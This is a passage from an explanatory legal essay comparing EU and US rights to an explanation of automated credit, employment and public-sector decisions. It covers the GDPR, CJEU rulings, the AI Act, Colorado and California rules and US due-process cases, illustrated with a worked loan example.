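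Recital 71, a passage in the preamble, says that safeguards should include a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Neither article uses the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties on their own.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, 2017) argues that the GDPR gives people only a right to be informed. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to give information before it makes any decision, so that information can only describe the system in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, the paper argues that it should have the same meaning.

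Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to exercise her other rights. They also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often infer why it produced her result. In the loan example, Ana could use the eight-row table and her own three answers to see exactly why the lender refused her. This is harder with a model that has hundreds of features, because a general description of the model may not explain the individual result.

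### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus such as SCHUFA sell scores to lenders but don't grant loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered how Article 22 applies to this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

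Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score could be a decision. The CJEU held that it could when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

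Under the alternative, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it, so a bureau whose scores determine the outcome must qualify for one of the exceptions. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception covered it, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions.

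Ana's lender calculates its own scores and refuses everyone below 0.65, so its refusals are automated decisions. Having an employee click "confirm" would probably not change this. In April 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated because the company had not shown that staff involvement was more than symbolic. In 2026 Uber was fined over automated deactivations. The lender would have a better argument that Article 22 doesn't apply if a credit officer examined Ana's file and sometimes overruled the model.

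The lender would also have to justify using automation. It might say that an automated decision is necessary for a loan contract, but Ana could reply that a person could have made the decision instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to remove that objection. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, and the contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. Both the European Parliament and the Council of member states would have to agree. The proposal would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals, but applicants would keep the right to contest them.

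### The phone contract that cost ten euros a month

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret.

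In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK little more than that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. CK still got no further information, because the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She then took the city to court.

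The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had particular reason to want a check because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

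The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between the EU's languages. Some versions stress that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be significant, and the Court took these meanings together. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision or give their view of it if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

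That settled the main dispute between Wachter's and Selbst's groups in favour of a right to an explanation. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated.

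The Vienna court had in effect asked whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation, and the CJEU left the word "exhaustive" out of its answer. It also did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK can use the opening words of Article 15(1) to check whether the data about her are correct, but the judgment doesn't guarantee her enough information to recalculate the score. The agency must, however, explain why the result it gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

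For profiling like CK's, the judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether it would suffice and did not say how many changes a company must mention. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is slightly more demanding. It says that a person must understand which of her data the company used "and how they have been used", while the corresponding sentence in the judgment mentions only which data. The rest of the judgment supports the fuller wording, since a list of features would hardly explain a procedure.

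The words "actually applied" should also affect the choice of explanation method. Both of Ana's counterfactuals are exactly true of the lender's formula. A LIME surrogate that puts her score at 0.625 instead of 0.60 describes a different formula, and a lender that sent it without disclosing the difference would be explaining a procedure it hadn't applied. The Court didn't discuss such methods, so this is an inference from its wording.

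Earlier national rulings had often required less. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria accepted explanations that gave only the aggregate weight of each factor across all cases. Such explanations can mislead people when features interact. On average over the eight kinds of applicant, low debt adds 0.15 to the loan model's score. Ben scores 0.50, so he would expect low debt to raise his score to 0.65 and get him a loan, but it would raise it only to 0.60. The CJEU now requires an explanation to cover the result as well as the mechanism, so Ben would have to be told this.

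### Who decides what is a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a lender's model could qualify. Under the GDPR, a person's access to their data should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting those secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

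Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

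If Ana's lender refused to reveal how it weighs length of residence, an authority could read the whole formula and order the lender to tell her about that feature only. The lender would no longer decide whether its own refusal was justified. But the authority's task at this stage is to decide on access, and the judgment does not require it to test the formula for discrimination.

CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says the judgment leaves open how much information a company must submit and what security measures will protect that information. CMS expects that some companies may prefer to explain more to the customer rather than send their secrets to a regulator. On the day of the judgment, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had cited trade secrets when a customer asked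 how it had calculated a mortgage rate.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling to SCHUFA in four judgments on 21 October 2026. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's letter. It put his probability of meeting his obligations at anything from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in response to enquiries from the same bank, and did not explain the difference.

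Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but for reasons less favourable to it than the result. If a score was decisive for whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The court rejected the general argument that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. It sent the cases back to Dresden because the judges there must examine whether each score was decisive. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the court found too vague.

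Someone who never saw the bank's file will find it hard to prove that a score was decisive. The judgments name six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. According to Pfitzer, it can be enough that the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent the score. But the court doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Someone who checks her base score before applying for a loan may therefore have no right to learn how SCHUFA calculated it.

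The judgments attracted little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scores they concern. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), argues that they should not be dismissed as outdated, because they set the direction for future cases. They also matter to people whose banks have not yet switched to the new score. For Ana, the most useful part of the judgments is the duty to explain how the types of data are weighted against each other. A lender that followed it could not mention her debt without also mentioning her short residence.

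### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The GDPR's right still depends on showing that a decision was solely automated, or that a lender drew strongly on a score. Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold: it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a credit officer makes the final decision. The directive requires member states to apply the national laws that implement it from 20 November 2026.

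A consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. As part of the intervention, she may also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer without delay, and must inform her if the assessment was automated, of her right to a human assessment, and of how to contest the decision. Where appropriate, it must also refer her to debt advice.

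Górski observes that "logic", "significance" and "effects" remain vague, and that a lender could offer anything from a statement that it used a computer to a full set of equations. Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment is the natural guide to interpreting it. Górski goes further and reads the article as requiring a legal justification.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, who use them. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it requires explanations for three audiences.

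| Article | Who must provide information | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities that check compliance | Technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions on the system's purpose, capabilities, limits and how to interpret its output |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

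The documents required by Articles 11 and 13 could contain much of the evidence that a refusal letter leaves out, including the choice of objective and the known risks, but those articles give Ana no right to see it. Only Article 86 entitles her to anything, namely "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

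An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses such as credit scoring, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 11 and 13, which are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, so read literally, it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, while an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring. No court appears to have resolved this.

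The issue may not matter for consumer loans, because under Article 86(3) the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The loan model also may not count as an AI system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple prediction systems, and a lender with a three-feature formula might claim that the Act doesn't apply. The GDPR and the directive apply however simple the formula is.

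Two Bulgarian courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In case C-806/24, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that he was entitled to know how its system had calculated the charges. The court's request contains 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). A question in case C-245/25, quoted by EU Law Radar, has wider implications. The court asks whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking an algorithm's result using professional skill and experience. If so, people would get an assurance that the result was correct instead of an account of how it was reached.

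In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86, which had not started to apply. Phone billing also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so C-806/24 was always unlikely to define the right.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A lender that accepts a duty to explain still has to choose a method, and the AI Act doesn't name any. Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank explanation methods. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms and kept the ten algorithms that appeared in at least ten surveys. A legal expert among them translated the Act's articles into technical properties. For Article 86, they required an explanation to name all the features that influenced the result and no others, remain stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. They counted resistance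 to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement.

The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, and the researchers then revised them using the literature, changing every one. Within each group of properties, they calculated a weighted average

Σ (λ × rating/5) / Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the plain average of the groups. A method gets no score for an article if it explains the wrong thing, as when it describes only individual cases and the article calls for general documentation.

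These are their Article 86 ratings for four of the methods, including the counterfactual program DiCE and Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always produces the same output.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

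SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14 together (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). The rankings stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

That test did not vary the ratings themselves, and the results depend heavily on them. DiCE got only 1 out of 5 for stability because its search can return different counterfactuals each time. If it had received a 4, as SHAP did, DiCE would also score 0.80 and tie for first place. For the loan model, a complete search of the eight kinds of applicant always finds the same counterfactuals, so the low rating wouldn't apply. SHAP's 4 seems too high for the version that uses sampling, because the top feature often changed between repeated runs on a large credit dataset.

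Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores don't prove compliance and only show how the methods they rated compare with each other. They plan to test the framework on real systems. Their ranking doesn't measure whether an applicant understands the explanation or can use it, although the CJEU bases the GDPR's right on that. A lender could use the table to rule out a poor method, but a high score would be weak evidence in court that a particular letter to an applicant was good enough.

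### Public bodies and the United Kingdom

Fundamental rights can limit which models a public body may use, as well as what it must explain about them. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and it did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and it noted that the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

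The CJEU took a related position in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the screening of air passengers for terrorism and serious crime. EU law required authorities to compare passenger data with criteria set in advance. The Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review. It added that passengers may lose their right to an effective remedy in court if nobody can understand why such a program flagged them. This response to opacity is stronger than an order to explain, since authorities can't use such systems at all. The ruling rests on the wording of the passenger data law and the seriousness of the intrusion, so it doesn't require private lenders to give up complex models.

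The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban with new Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means in more situations. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Tight limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give people information about any significant decision made solely by automated means and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take the CJEU's recent judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

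### What the lender would have to tell Ana

If Ana lived in an EU country that had put the Consumer Credit Directive into effect, the lender could meet its duties with a letter like this:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision without an employee taking part. The program used three facts about you: you have a steady income, you have high debts, and you have lived at your present address for only a short time. We use these facts because, in our records of past loans, people with steady incomes, low debts and long residence repaid more often. From those records, the program estimated that 60 in 100 people with your answers would repay. We lend when the estimate is at least 65. Your steady income raised your estimate by 20. Low debt would have raised it by another 20, or long residence by another 10. Either would have been enough for us to grant the loan.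 The estimate describes people with the same three answers and may be wrong about you, because the program used no other information about your circumstances. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it. You can also reply to this letter to ask one of our employees to explain the assessment, hear your point of view and review the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court. We enclose the address of a free debt advice service.

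Under the directive, the lender must promptly tell Ana that it refused her application and used automation, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. But she would have to request the detailed explanation, under Article 18(8) of the directive or Article 15 of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the lender normally has a month to reply.

The sentence on why the lender uses these facts follows official guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board has endorsed. Górski quotes their advice that an organisation should explain why it considers the categories of data pertinent. The warning that the estimate may be wrong reflects the directive's reference to risks. The legal basis for including the cutoff of 65 is less certain, since neither law expressly requires the lender to disclose it. But without it, Ana couldn't see why a 60 percent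 chance of repayment led to a refusal.

It is also unclear whether the lender must tell Ana about both changes that would have got her the loan. The lender could report only the change in debt and cite the CJEU's remark that it may be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result. Ana could answer that this doesn't explain the procedure actually applied, because the program also counted her residence against her. The German judgments support her, although they don't bind courts in other countries.

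Even the full letter doesn't include the gap in approval rates between newcomers and settled residents, or the lender's reasons for its design choices. Article 15 covers Ana's own data and the decision about her, so she would need another legal route to get that information.

The letter does disclose that residence counted, which gives Ana a legal argument. Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". Ana could argue that the time she has spent at an address is not a financial circumstance. The lender would reply that it helps to predict repayment. A court would then have to decide whether helping to predict repayment is enough to make a fact about someone's life an economic circumstance.

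## What United States law requires a decision-maker to disclose

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. What a person can learn depends on who made the decision, what it concerned and which state the person lives in. If Ana applied for her loan in Denver, federal law would require the lender to give her its main reasons for refusing, whether it used a model or a loan officer. If an employer used a similar model to turn her down for a job, federal law usually would not require it to give any reason. If a public agency cut her benefits, she could seek the reasons under the Constitution.

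### The adverse action notice

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons, known as an adverse action notice. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to respond, and it can either send the reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks these rules.

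Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score, so telling Ana that she scored 0.60 and needed 0.65 wouldn't be enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repayment. The official commentary gives the example of "age of automobile".

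However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the commentary's example, which is also feature C of the loan model, a notice may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. Ana's whole explanation could therefore be two phrases, "amount of debt" and "length of residence". It need not include her score, the threshold, or the fact that either change alone would have got her the loan.

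Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know that they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their chances and to be able to correct mistakes. Two phrases can serve some of these purposes. For example, if Ana has no debts, she can tell from the phrase "amount of debt" that something in her file is wrong.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relies on a credit bureau's report to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons for refusing credit, because they may differ from the factors that lowered the bureau's score.

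### Complexity as an excuse

Regulators wrote most of these rules with loan officers and simple points systems in mind. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) considers lenders whose models are too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It concludes that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender therefore can't use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that relies on them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models.

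In September 2023 the bureau issued a second circular, 2023-03, about the sample forms in Regulation B. Many lenders used the forms' checklists of reasons, which date from a time when lenders considered far fewer kinds of data. The bureau warned lenders against ticking the closest item when the real reason wasn't listed. For example, if a model led a lender to deny someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

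The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. Neither has an exception for complex models, and the bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact did not change the notice requirements. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about checking post-hoc explanations, but a lender accused of sending false reasons would still want evidence that its explanation program was accurate.

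### From attributions to reason codes

A lender that uses a model usually automates the notices as well. A program compares the applicant with a reference group and calculates how much each feature raised or lowered her score. It drops the features that helped her, combines those that measure much the same thing, and ranks the rest. Each item on the list has a reason code for a standard phrase, and the program prints the first few phrases. Lenders rarely print more than four, because the commentary advises that a longer list is unlikely to help.

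The commentary approves two reference groups but doesn't require either. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The lender then picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the group's average. Any other method is acceptable if it gives substantially similar results.

The two approved methods can produce different reasons for Ana's denial. The difference is easiest to calculate with the scorecard version of the loan model, which gives 5 points for a steady income, 3 for low debt and 2 for long residence, and passes applicants who score at least 6. Ana scores 5. The example assumes that all eight combinations of these features are equally common among applicants.

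| Ana compared with | Income | Debt | Residence | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants with 7 points | 0 | 0 | −2 | residence |
| Approved applicants with 7 or 8 points | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | debt, residence |
| All applicants | +2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | debt, residence |

The applicants with 7 points have a steady income and long residence but high debt, as Ana does, so debt is not a difference between her and them. Raising the upper limit of "slightly above" from 7 points to 8 adds applicants with low debt to the comparison, and debt becomes the first reason. SHAP ranks the reasons in the same orders for the original formula when it uses the same comparison groups.

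A lender that did not want to mention residence could compare Ana with all applicants and list only the first reason. She would have a good argument that this broke the rule against omitting a principal reason, but nothing in the notice would prompt her to make it.

### Colorado's statute

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on automated decisions, in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

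An organisation has duties under the statute if an automated tool "materially influences" its decision. This means that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. A human decision-maker doesn't take the decision outside the law. The duties arise at three points:

1. Before using the tool, the organisation must give clear notice that it does so. A prominent link or public posting near the point of contact is enough.
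2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the role the tool played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more information, including the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.
3. If the person asks, the organisation must explain how to obtain and correct the data, and must offer human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

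The statute doesn't expressly require the organisation to give its reasons. It does require that the human reviewer have access to the principal factors behind the tool's output, so on the text alone, an employee reviewing the decision to refuse Ana has a stronger claim to an explanation than Ana does. An organisation may withhold trade secrets only if it tells the person that it is withholding something. A lender's federal notice can also satisfy the Colorado duties, but only if it contains what Colorado requires. A standard notice would need a few extra lines about the tool and the applicant's rights.

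The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and may use them to fill the gap. Draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published in August would require decision-makers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a generic reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. Regulation B rules out the same phrase for lenders. The draft would extend something like the credit notice to jobs, housing and insurance. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer would be breaking the rules if its software supplier couldn't provide the reasons.

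Businesses objected to several parts of a revised draft from 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) opposed a duty to name each source of personal data because the statute refers only to "types, categories, and sources". The draft would also presume that a tool influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw the tool's output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objected that a reviewer can reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but only the organisation has evidence of how its reviewers work, and the draft lets it rebut the presumption.

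The Chamber also opposed giving people their final scores on request, partly on the grounds that they could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. Eight applicants with different answers could do this to the loan model by pooling their scores to reconstruct the whole table. A model with hundreds of features would take far more people to reconstruct, so the objection is weaker for the complex models that companies have most reason to protect. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for them jointly with two other groups.

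Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and it gives Ana no new right to sue. If a violation can be fixed, the organisation usually gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement begins.

### California's rules

California's rules also apply in full from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer decisions and require more detail about how a tool works. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply only if a tool replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business avoids them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado has no size limit (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

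At or before the time it collects the data, the business must tell people the tool's specific purpose, how the tool processes personal information, what kind of output it produces and how the business uses that output. The business must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer, with exceptions for some decisions on hiring, admissions and work.

After a decision, a person can ask for information about the tool's "logic". The answer must enable her to understand how the tool processed her information to produce its output about her. It "may include" the parameters and the output, but the regulation does not require either. She can also learn how the business used the output and whether anything else contributed to the decision. This comes closer than Regulation B to requiring an explanation of how a factor affected the result, since "length of residence" alone would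 hardly let anyone understand how a model had processed her data.

The disclosure requirement has two weak points. First, a business can leave trade secrets out of its answer. It must explain the basis for a refusal, but the requirement includes no procedure for the person to have an authority examine the secret first. Second, a business that has used a tool on someone more than four times in a year can report the factors that mattered on average. A delivery company that allocates shifts by software could therefore give a driver a yearly summary that doesn't explain why she lost her shifts one week.

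As a loan applicant, Ana would probably gain nothing from these rules. They list lending among the decisions they cover, but California's privacy act exempts personal information governed by federal financial privacy law. Colorado's statute has no such general exemption, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that the statute will therefore shape policy more widely.

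| | Federal credit law | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit, with or without a model | Seven areas, if a tool materially influences the decision | Five areas, if no employee is meaningfully involved |
| When the person learns | Usually within 30 days of a completed application | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Before use, and on request afterwards |
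| What the business must explain | The principal reasons | The tool's role, and under the draft rules the principal reasons | How the tool processed the person's data and how the business used the output |
| Who can enforce it | Applicants and federal agencies | The attorney general | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

The European duty is broader than any of these. After the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, a company must explain the procedure it actually applied to a person's data, and an authority or court decides what it may withhold as a trade secret. An American lender only has to name the factors behind a refusal. But European applicants usually have to ask for the detailed explanation, and they have argued for years about when the right to it applies. Every refused applicant in America gets a notice that either gives the reasons or says she can have them, and nobody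 has to establish first whether the decision was automated. The short American list may be as useful as the European explanation for spotting a wrong entry in an applicant's file, but she would need the European explanation to argue that a lender gives residence too much weight.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI but have not yet displaced either set of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

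Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine thought xAI's case might still delay the replacement. But on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan told companies to expect both states' rules to take effect on 1 January.

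### Due process when the government decides

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which generally means notice and a fair chance to respond. To decide what process is due, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government. The due process requirement does not bind private lenders and employers, but people have used it to challenge secret or unreliable formulas in schools, welfare programmes and criminal courts.

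Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from the company SAS that compared pupils' test results with predicted results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. The judge reasoned that a score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and that teachers had no way to find out. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, which made the district reluctant to fix errors.

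The court was concerned that the teachers had general descriptions of the method but not enough access to repeat the calculation. It suggested that if a public body can't reconcile a secret formula with due process, the remedy is to stop using the formula. It did not order SAS to publish its secrets. The ruling was not a final judgment, but the district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

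In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their Medicaid budgets for care at home. Many had their budgets cut, and the notices gave the new amount without adequately explaining the reduction. The state had at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts until people received proper notice. The following year the trial court found that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, because the state had built it on poor data and not tested it properly. Explaining the budgets was therefore not enough, and the state also had to repair the formula and test it regularly.

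The Wisconsin Supreme Court required much less disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the secret risk assessment tool that ProPublica also examined. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed his answers.

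The court rejected the argument. Loomis could check the questions and answers, and the trial judge had said that other factors supported the same sentence. But the court forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains the scores. The warning must state that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that studies have raised concerns about minority defendants, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

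Houston's teachers had a claim to check how their scores were calculated, Idaho's claimants won an explanation and a better formula, and Loomis's case led to a warning to judges. The difference partly reflects how much each decision depended on the output. A Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score, and Idaho's formula set the budget, while a Wisconsin judge was supposed to have independent grounds for the sentence. But a warning that scores may be biased doesn't help a judge tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

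### Disclosure in hiring lawsuits

Rejected job applicants have usually had to sue to find out how software treated them, relying on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

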